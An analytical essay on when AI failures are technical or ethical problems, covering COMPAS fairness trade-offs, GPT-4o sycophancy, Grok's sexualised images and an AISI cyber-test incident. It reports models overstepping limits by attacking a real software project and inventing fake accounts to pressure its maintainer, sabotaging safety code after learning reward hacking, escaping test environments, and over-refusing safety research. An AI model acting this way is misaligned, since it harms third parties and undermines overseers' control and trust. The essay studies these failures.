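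| Solutionism | Ask whether technology is the best answer | A court buys software to predict who will miss a hearing, when many defendants may miss hearings because they are poor |

The framing trap is easy to miss because the software may pass every test. A developer might promise that if a court uses certain cut-off scores, differences in how it treats racial groups will stay below a fixed percentage. The promise fails if a judge overrides the scores more often for some defendants than for others.

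Programmers fall into the portability trap partly because reusing code is normally a sign of skill. A model that sorts people into two groups can sort job applicants or defendants, but its mistakes have different consequences in each setting. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, they lose their chance at the job, and if it wrongly accepts one, the employer wastes an interview. In court, a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous may lose their freedom.

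The solutionism trap would be a serious danger for the developers of the hypothetical assistant for lonely people. They could spend months making it less clingy, and test every improvement, without asking whether the company should sell it.

Selbst and colleagues base the traps on theory and examples, so their paper doesn't show how often teams fall into them. Developers can't model all of society, so they suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical one, such as how judges respond to a score. A developer could study this by watching some judges use the score.

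### Why mathematics can't choose a definition of fairness

The best-known dispute over fairness in software concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

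Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why, using four quantities for each group:

- The **base rate** (*p*) is the share of people in the group who reoffend.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people who reoffend despite a low-risk rating.
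- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend but receive a high-risk rating anyway.

To be exact, the false negative rate counts only the people who reoffend, and divides those the tool missed by all of them. The four quantities are related by this formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. If a share *p* of the group reoffends, the tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

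Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending scores two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of Group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of Group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags will reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and the tool misses 20% of those who will reoffend (an FNR of 0.2).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool correctly flags | 400 | 160 |
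| People the tool wrongly flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely as those in Group B to get a high-risk rating. Yet the tool is equally good at identifying people in both groups who will reoffend, and its high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both.

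A developer who wants to remove the difference in false positive rates has to create another one:

- To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping its PPV at 0.8, the tool would have to miss 80% of the people in that group who reoffend. It would still miss only 20% in Group B.
- To raise Group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its FNR at 0.2, the tool would have to flag 160 people wrongly. A high-risk rating would then be correct half the time in Group B and 80% of the time in Group A.

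No other adjustment avoids the problem. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ in the formula. For any tool that catches someone, the false positive rates must then differ too, unless the base rates are equal or there are no false positives.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap in false positive rates was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

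*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. The paper considers three conditions. The first is that a given score means the same thing in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in each group. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

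Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a tool can nearly meet them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges, so a court can't avoid the choice by no longer using the software.

Somebody must therefore decide which inequality to accept. Selbst and colleagues suggest that a court might care most about equalising false positives, because those mistakes keep people locked up. But Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Even those estimates depend on value choices about how months in jail compare with the harm to a victim.

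The base rate may also partly reflect policing. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which isn't the same as committing another crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups. A developer who uses arrests as the measure has therefore made a value choice before calculating anything.

The formula shows that some inequality is unavoidable, but a tool can still be much more unequal than it needs to be, and engineers can fix the avoidable part. The developer still needs someone with authority to choose between the remaining options. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

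### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

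OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2, 2025, and described the training and the launch decision in more detail.

Developers train models like GPT-4o partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

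Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no major problem with the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process had no specific test for it, and nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it.

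OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, relying on the positive response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had already made the value choice to discourage sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. But when the company decided whether to launch the model, it relied heavily on whether users liked it, and people often like flattery. User approval replaced users' interests as the standard, though nobody at OpenAI had decided that it should.

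Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user tests over the experts. That seems right in this case, although experts' impressions aren't always more reliable than numbers. OpenAI says these checks involve "judgment and taste". When experts' impressions conflict with the numbers, the company should at least find out why before it launches.

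Before the rollback, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, with further tests for high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measures or people's impressions, and even if user tests looked good.

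OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, and the safety report it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included some. It has held back some later models too. The hardest promise to keep was to block a popular model because a few testers found it too agreeable, and neither step shows whether OpenAI would now do that.

Some OpenAI staff also gave technical explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one who blamed the hidden instructions that launched with the update, and another who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. Both may be right, but a better training signal still wouldn't settle how much a chatbot should challenge a person who wants reassurance.

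In its first explanation, OpenAI proposed letting users choose between several personalities, because no single default could suit everyone. That respects people's preferences about tone, but it is a poor answer for someone with delusions, who may choose the personality that agrees with them. OpenAI also said it was looking for ways to give the public more influence over ChatGPT's default behaviour, which would at least recognise that engineers shouldn't make the decision alone.

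### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children.

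On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics considered this insulting and ineffective. Subscribers had given the company their names and payment details, which might have discouraged some abuse. But Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* reported that nonsubscribers could still use the tool in Grok's separate app or on its website. The British prime minister's office complained that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

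X announced stronger limits on January 14. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that these stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. However, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked people from *generating* such images only where they were illegal. The second limit was a technical measure, but relying on local law was a value choice. A woman whose country had no law against such images would get less protection, although the picture could humiliate her just as much.

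The limits reduced the harm but did not end it. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* says Grok's public account stopped producing such images in the same large numbers. But Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes tests in which nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images and warned it that the people shown did not consent. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so the technical problem could clearly be solved.

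Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, was investigating X's conduct as well as the filter. It had contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced the new limits, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. It was examining whether X had properly assessed the risk beforehand and whether X had removed illegal images quickly once it knew about them.

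In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because British law didn't generally cover images that a chatbot made for one person without searching the internet. The law could cover the same image if that person shared it with other users. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, which covered whether they had built in suitable safeguards.

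By October, Ofcom had asked X how it assessed risks, how easily users could report illegal content and how it decided what to remove. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open, with no findings on illegal content. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from such content, after X fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on January 26. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls it a "critical stress test" for that law, whose rules on systemic risks should have helped prevent the scandal.

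Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges in its complaint that for the companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The states allege that the companies promoted a "spicy mode" and misled consumers about the protections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* also reports an allegation that the team testing Grok's safeguards had shrunk to two or three people. The company replied that it prohibits such images, had strengthened its protections, and now uses automated classifiers to check requests and results.

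If the states are right, the companies knew about the value choice and made it badly rather than overlooking it. If the companies are right, they found a fault and promptly repaired it. Either way, a better filter can't show who decided to release the tool, what risks they considered, or why they accepted them.

### Toolkits that make ethics look like engineering

Developers who want help with ethics often turn to a *toolkit*, a collection of advice, activities or software. Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). They found the toolkits in 2021, partly by searching online as a developer might, and left out those that few people seemed to use.

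Most of the toolkits presented ethics largely as technical work for individual technical staff. Many told developers to involve a wider range of people, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if a manager ignored them. The engineer on the insurance software already had a technical fix but needed a way to challenge the people who rejected it.

Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety, so their study can't show what share of all toolkits have this weakness, and newer ones may be better. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the five abstraction traps into questions for a team. One is which values might "take a back seat" if the team introduces the technology. The question is good, but an engineer still needs someone in authority who will listen to the answer.

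Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that ethics work in the technology industry concentrates on how to build better technology and neglects whether to build it, or who gets to decide. Improving a design can help people, but individual engineers usually have little power over a company's strategy. A toolkit that gives them more responsibility without more power may make this worse, because managers can cite the completed exercise as evidence that somebody dealt with the ethics.

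### The case for technical fixes

Alvin Weinberg, the American physicist who popularised the term "technological fix" in the 1960s, meant it as a recommendation, though people now often use it as an insult. He wanted to use technology to solve social problems with little or no change in people's behaviour. Persuading millions of people to behave better is slow and often fails, while a useful device can help before they change. Seatbelts, for example, save careless drivers without making them more careful. Weinberg accepted that a fix might leave deeper causes in place, but he thought it could give people time to deal with them.

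Measurement can also reveal harms that nobody could see otherwise. A Black patient who missed out on extra care could not have told from their own case that the health tool was biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the pattern only by comparing many patients, and ProPublica needed data on thousands of defendants to discover the difference in COMPAS's mistakes.

Researchers also helped show the scale of the Grok problem by counting images. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of the images it examined. Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women. The researchers used another AI model to estimate ages and found that 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or under. Such estimates are imperfect, but they make it much harder for a company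 to dismiss the complaints as a few isolated cases.

A fairness measure is dangerous only when people forget that someone chose it. In the COMPAS dispute, mathematics helped clarify the value choice. Before the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, ProPublica and Northpointe could each claim that the other had used the wrong test. The proofs showed that better engineering couldn't satisfy both sides, so their disagreement was partly about which mistakes matter most.

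Technical fixes can also work much faster than public debate. X restricted Grok's editing of real people's photographs nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools did not take effect until December 2026, and Ofcom's investigation was still open nine months after it began. The filter was incomplete, but someone whose photograph was circulating in January needed it immediately.

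There was also little reason to delay that filter for an ethical discussion, because most people already agreed that nobody should make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. A technical fix may be enough when people agree on what the software should do and it fails to do it. Sycophancy is harder because people disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be. OpenAI was right to restore the earlier GPT-4o quickly, but this only returned users to the previous balance between support and honesty.

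A company can apply a fix immediately and assign the value choice to a named person as a separate, open task. Ofcom did something similar when it welcomed X's new limits but kept investigating how the images had spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Lawmakers had already decided what the companies should prevent, and the companies will need good engineers to comply.

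## When a technical fault is handled as a moral one

After a serious failure, people often look for someone to blame or a principle to defend. A company can discipline an employee, hold a long debate about its values or announce that a model behaved dishonestly, and still leave the faulty part in place. This technical-as-ethical error is tempting because these responses show that the company takes the harm seriously, and because finding someone to blame usually takes less time than finding the cause.

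### When one person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs much of the force of a crash, which protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She adds that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in a definition reproduced by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

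Airline pilots are especially exposed to blame when automation fails. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of its time in the air, yet American regulations and courts hold the pilots responsible for operating the aircraft.

Investigators often stop at the operator because the operator is easy to find. Their name is in the log, and they were the last person who could have prevented the accident. The people who decided how many alarms could sound at once, or what the screen would show, may have done so years earlier. If the company replaces the operator, the next one will have the same alarms and screen.

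An operator who is partly at fault can still be a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs blame for a system's failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. They also found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, a fault that would have remained however attentive the driver was. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

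Anthropic's models learn partly from practice tasks, and automated monitors flag tasks that a model can pass by cheating. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic had been producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and every flag needed a human decision. Blaming the reviewers and telling them to be more careful would have been the obvious response, but it would have left both problems in place. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the monitors more precise, which should help whoever does the reviewing.

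### Blameless post-mortems

Teams that run large online services have a procedure for this problem, called a *blameless post-mortem*. Etsy, an online marketplace, helped popularise it in 2012, and Google teaches it to its engineers. After an outage, the people involved write down what happened, when it happened, and what each of them knew at the time. They assume that everyone had a sensible reason for acting as they did, and try to find it. They then list the conditions that allowed the failure and assign someone to make each repair.

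Suppose an engineer deletes a live database after mistaking it for a test copy. If the company decides the engineer was careless, it may issue a warning and change nothing else. A blameless post-mortem would be more likely to find that the two databases had almost identical names and that one command could delete either without confirmation. Engineers can fix both problems, and they are more likely to hear about such problems when people don't expect punishment and so have less reason to leave out embarrassing details.

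The method would also suit the case of the chatbot that stopped mentioning outside help when a suicidal user declined it. Saying only that the safety lead approved a dangerous model would identify a person but leave the next safety lead with the same faulty launch test, which ended after the chatbot's first reply.

Someone who falsifies a test result or hides a known danger still deserves blame, because they have done more than make a mistake, and clearer database names won't help. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person, with the same information and workload, would have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person involved will achieve little.

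Managers can fail that test too, especially when a fault recurs. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because doing so could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that caused the company to do so. One affected a small number of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6. Another exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process during Claude Mythos's training, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

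Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error. This criticism blames people who had a warning and the power to act on it, and it identifies something to fix. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them, partly to make such accidents less likely.

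### When a debate about values replaces measurement

Users sometimes complain that a chatbot is preachy. Inside a company, the complaint can become an argument between staff who want to trust adults and staff who want to prevent harm. Both sides may have good points, but they could argue for months without anyone checking how many requests the product refuses by mistake, or which part of it refuses them.

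Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful prompts but also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of its 20,930 blocks are mistakes.

The filter sounds accurate, and it does treat 98% of harmless prompts correctly. But harmful prompts are so rare that even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces most of the blocks. If *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *t* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, then:

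Share of blocks that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

Changing one number at a time shows which repairs would help.

| Change to the example | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |
| The filter catches 99% of harmful prompts | 990 | 19,980 | 95% |
| The filter wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless prompts | 950 | 999 | 51% |
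| 10,000 of the prompts are harmful | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |

Blocking fewer harmless prompts changes the result a great deal, while catching more harmful ones has little effect. The last row also shows why a filter that works well in testing can work poorly in use. Test sets often contain many harmful prompts, but real traffic may contain very few.

Someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a week can expect this filter to block about one of them. They see a refusal, perhaps with a short lecture, and may conclude that the company thinks badly of them, because they can't see that the target is rare and the filter is imprecise. If staff accept that explanation, they may rewrite the lecture in a friendlier tone, and the filter will go on blocking the same 19,980 prompts. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms come to expect them, which may be one reason Anthropic's reviewers dismissed flags that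 were correct.

Once the company has counted the mistakes, it still has a value choice to make. Suppose engineers could adjust the filter so that it catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless ones. It would block 17,982 fewer harmless prompts and let through 150 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 120 to 1. That trade is good if the harmful prompts ask for insults, and probably terrible if they ask for help with a biological weapon. Someone with authority has to decide, but they would know what they were choosing between. A better filter could reduce both kinds of mistake and make the choice less painful.

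Recent evidence on needless refusals is patchy. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. Newer models may have improved. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, thezvi judged that the model was very good at refusing harmful requests without adding many unnecessary refusals. That is one commentator's reading of a developer's own tests, and it is little evidence of how often a filter outside the model interferes with legitimate requests.

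Filters outside the model can be hard to recognise. When cybersecurity filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has an older model answer it instead. A user who gets a weaker answer might suspect that Fable 5 is being lazy or holding back, even though a different model wrote it. The cause was also hidden in Lyu and colleagues' mental-health checker, where much of the extra blocking came from answers in the wrong format. In both cases an engineer could find the reason in the records, but only if someone asks for them before the argument about values begins.

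### Reading character into a model's behaviour

People also explain a model's behaviour by its character. They may call a model defiant when it refuses to help with safety research, or a liar when it gives a false answer. These descriptions might turn out to be useful, but staff who accept them too early may stop looking for a technical cause.

The most detailed criticism of this habit comes from inside AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children were understandably impressed. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee,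 Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of AI, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Fewer people know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

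Other studies lack a comparison that could rule out a more mundane explanation. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers concluded that evaluators must worry about models hiding their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. Some researchers also never specify what would count as scheming. They give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and treat any wavering as a warning sign. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered in the same way between two desserts.

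Summerfield and colleagues' last criticism concerns words such as "pretending", "willing" and "knows", which imply that a model has beliefs and intentions. A model that can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations doesn't necessarily know that someone is testing it now. Cheong and colleagues raise a related question about phrases such as "the agent decided". Summerfield and colleagues accept that such language is hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, but they want researchers to justify it. To claim deception, for example, a researcher must show that the model gave someone false information while maintaining an accurate representation of the truth.

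The paper also answers objections expected from other researchers. Four are directly relevant to how a company should handle a report.

| Objection | Summerfield and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
| A single alarming case is enough when the worst outcome is a catastrophe | It can reveal a risk, but only repeated tests can show whether it reflects a tendency or chance |
| Models improve too quickly for slow, careful studies | This is partly true, and early release is sometimes right, but the field has leaned too far towards speed |
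| The models' written reasoning shows that they are scheming | It is suggestive, but may reflect only part of what produces the answer |
| Scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept weaker evidence of it | The size of a danger should not change how people assess the evidence for it |

The fourth answer is correct about what to believe but incomplete as advice on what to do. A company can pause a model because it *might* be dangerous without concluding that the model is a schemer. Keeping the decision to pause separate from that conclusion makes it easier to act early, since nobody has to win an argument about the model's intentions first.

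Events have also weakened the critique's 2025 objection that many examples came from contrived stories, in which researchers had left a model few other ways to reach its goal. By the summer of 2026, models had taken harmful actions against real people and companies without anyone asking them to. That made it more important to compare explanations properly, and AISI soon had to do so for an incident of its own.

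### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by having each try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorized actions outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

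There were more ordinary possibilities than dishonesty, though a dishonest AI makes an easy headline. The model had been working in a simulation and might have mistaken a real person for part of it. In its first report, AISI said it did not yet know when, or whether, the model had recognised that its actions were real. The Record reported that AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

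*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a fuller investigation that the institute published in October, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, so the researchers could edit that summary and see what changed. In some replays they let the model carry on, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions. In others they stopped and asked it whether going ahead would harm a real person. The investigation follows much of the advice of Summerfield and colleagues, who had criticised a study that Järviniemi co-wrote.

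| Possible explanation | How the researchers tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model had too little evidence that its target was real | They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person | It continued the attack in every replay they observed |
| Nobody had clearly ruled out the attack | They also added a section telling it not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 replays |
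| It was simply poor at weighing evidence | They compared its justifications with those of less capable Anthropic models | The less capable models gave fewer clearly invalid ones |
| The behaviour was unique to one model | They put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios | Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer |

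The first two rows matter most. Adding information about the victim made no measurable difference to the model's conduct, although after about four additions the model usually stated, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person. A direct prohibition stopped the attack most of the time. An honest mistake about the simulation therefore can't fully explain the model's conduct. Evaluators can apply the second result by stating the limits of a test as instructions, but instructions aren't a sufficient safeguard, since 3 failures in 25 is far too many when the target is a person.

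Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. If the model were merely careless with evidence, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

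Summerfield and colleagues warned about words like "motivated". Here the investigators' use of it is largely justified, because it refers to a pattern that they counted and compared across models. They also qualify it, saying that the motivation was probably to complete the task but that this is hard to analyse. They had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, and much of their evidence is text that the models produced about themselves. The gap between what models said and what they did also depends partly on the question. It was clear in six models when the investigators asked about harm, but in three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

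Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company knew about the permissive settings, and it counted unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. The settings explain how the model could reach a real person, but not why it invented several more people to pressure that person. Whatever its reasoning represented about the maintainer, the model had created the accounts itself, so inventing these people comes closer to meeting Summerfield and colleagues' test for deception than its mistaken statements about the simulation do.

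Anthropic also had a practical reason to take the conduct seriously. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes the company as saying that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". A model that reasons its way around a limit in a security test might do the same when handling a company's accounts. If Anthropic had only called this dishonesty, it would have been treating a technical fault as a moral one, but it published the description as part of an investigation into causes.

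Blaming the model can also protect people, the reverse of what Elish described. Saying "the AI went rogue" draws attention away from whoever left the internet connection on. AISI avoided this by saying that secure test environments are essential whether or not a model behaves as intended. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and stop at the technical explanation. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests run by an outside company. Forkast reports that Anthropic first described the case involving Mythos 5 as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Someone had left open an internet connection that the models had been told did not exist, which was a real fault, but closing it would have fixed only part of the problem. By the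 end of August, Anthropic had added two alignment failures to its diagnosis: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models do better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its analysis of the July 30 incidents, Anthropic says it thinks changes to its training tasks explain the improvement. Another possible explanation is that newer models more often recognise when their behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of the simulated scenarios, and later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often. A company that praised the new models for their good character would therefore be making the same mistake as one that condemned the old model too soon.

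### What faulty training tasks can do

During reinforcement learning, a model may exploit a flaw in a task to collect the reward without doing the work, for example by making a program report that it passed tests it never ran. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It looks like a purely technical fault, because an engineer can repair the task and check that the trick no longer works.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They first trained a model on documents, about 1% of which described tricks that would work on some of the company's real training tasks. This alone did not significantly change its results on tests of misaligned behaviour, and the model cheated less than 1% of the time. They then trained it on those tasks with reinforcement learning. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave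 in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The study also tested a simple remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The flaw in the tasks was the same in both cases, so how far the bad behaviour spread also depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as a violation.

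It is hard to judge whether someone has mistaken a technical fault for a moral one, because a few badly written training tasks may give a model a general tendency to deceive. An engineer who says "it's a bug in the tasks" and a colleague who says "this model is dishonest" can both be right. Repairing the tasks will protect the next model but won't remove the tendency from this one.

Anthropic repeated the idea on a larger scale in 2026. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's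 public models misbehaved to the same degree. That comparison is good evidence that cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the July incidents. Anthropic says it doesn't believe faulty tasks were the only cause.

Describing a model's character more precisely can help developers fix the fault. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and described their behaviour as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. A score-seeking model should be most dangerous on difficult, graded tasks, so developers can look for the behaviour there and examine the tasks that rewarded it. By contrast, a model with a long-term scheme might behave perfectly on every task until it had an opportunity to act on the scheme.

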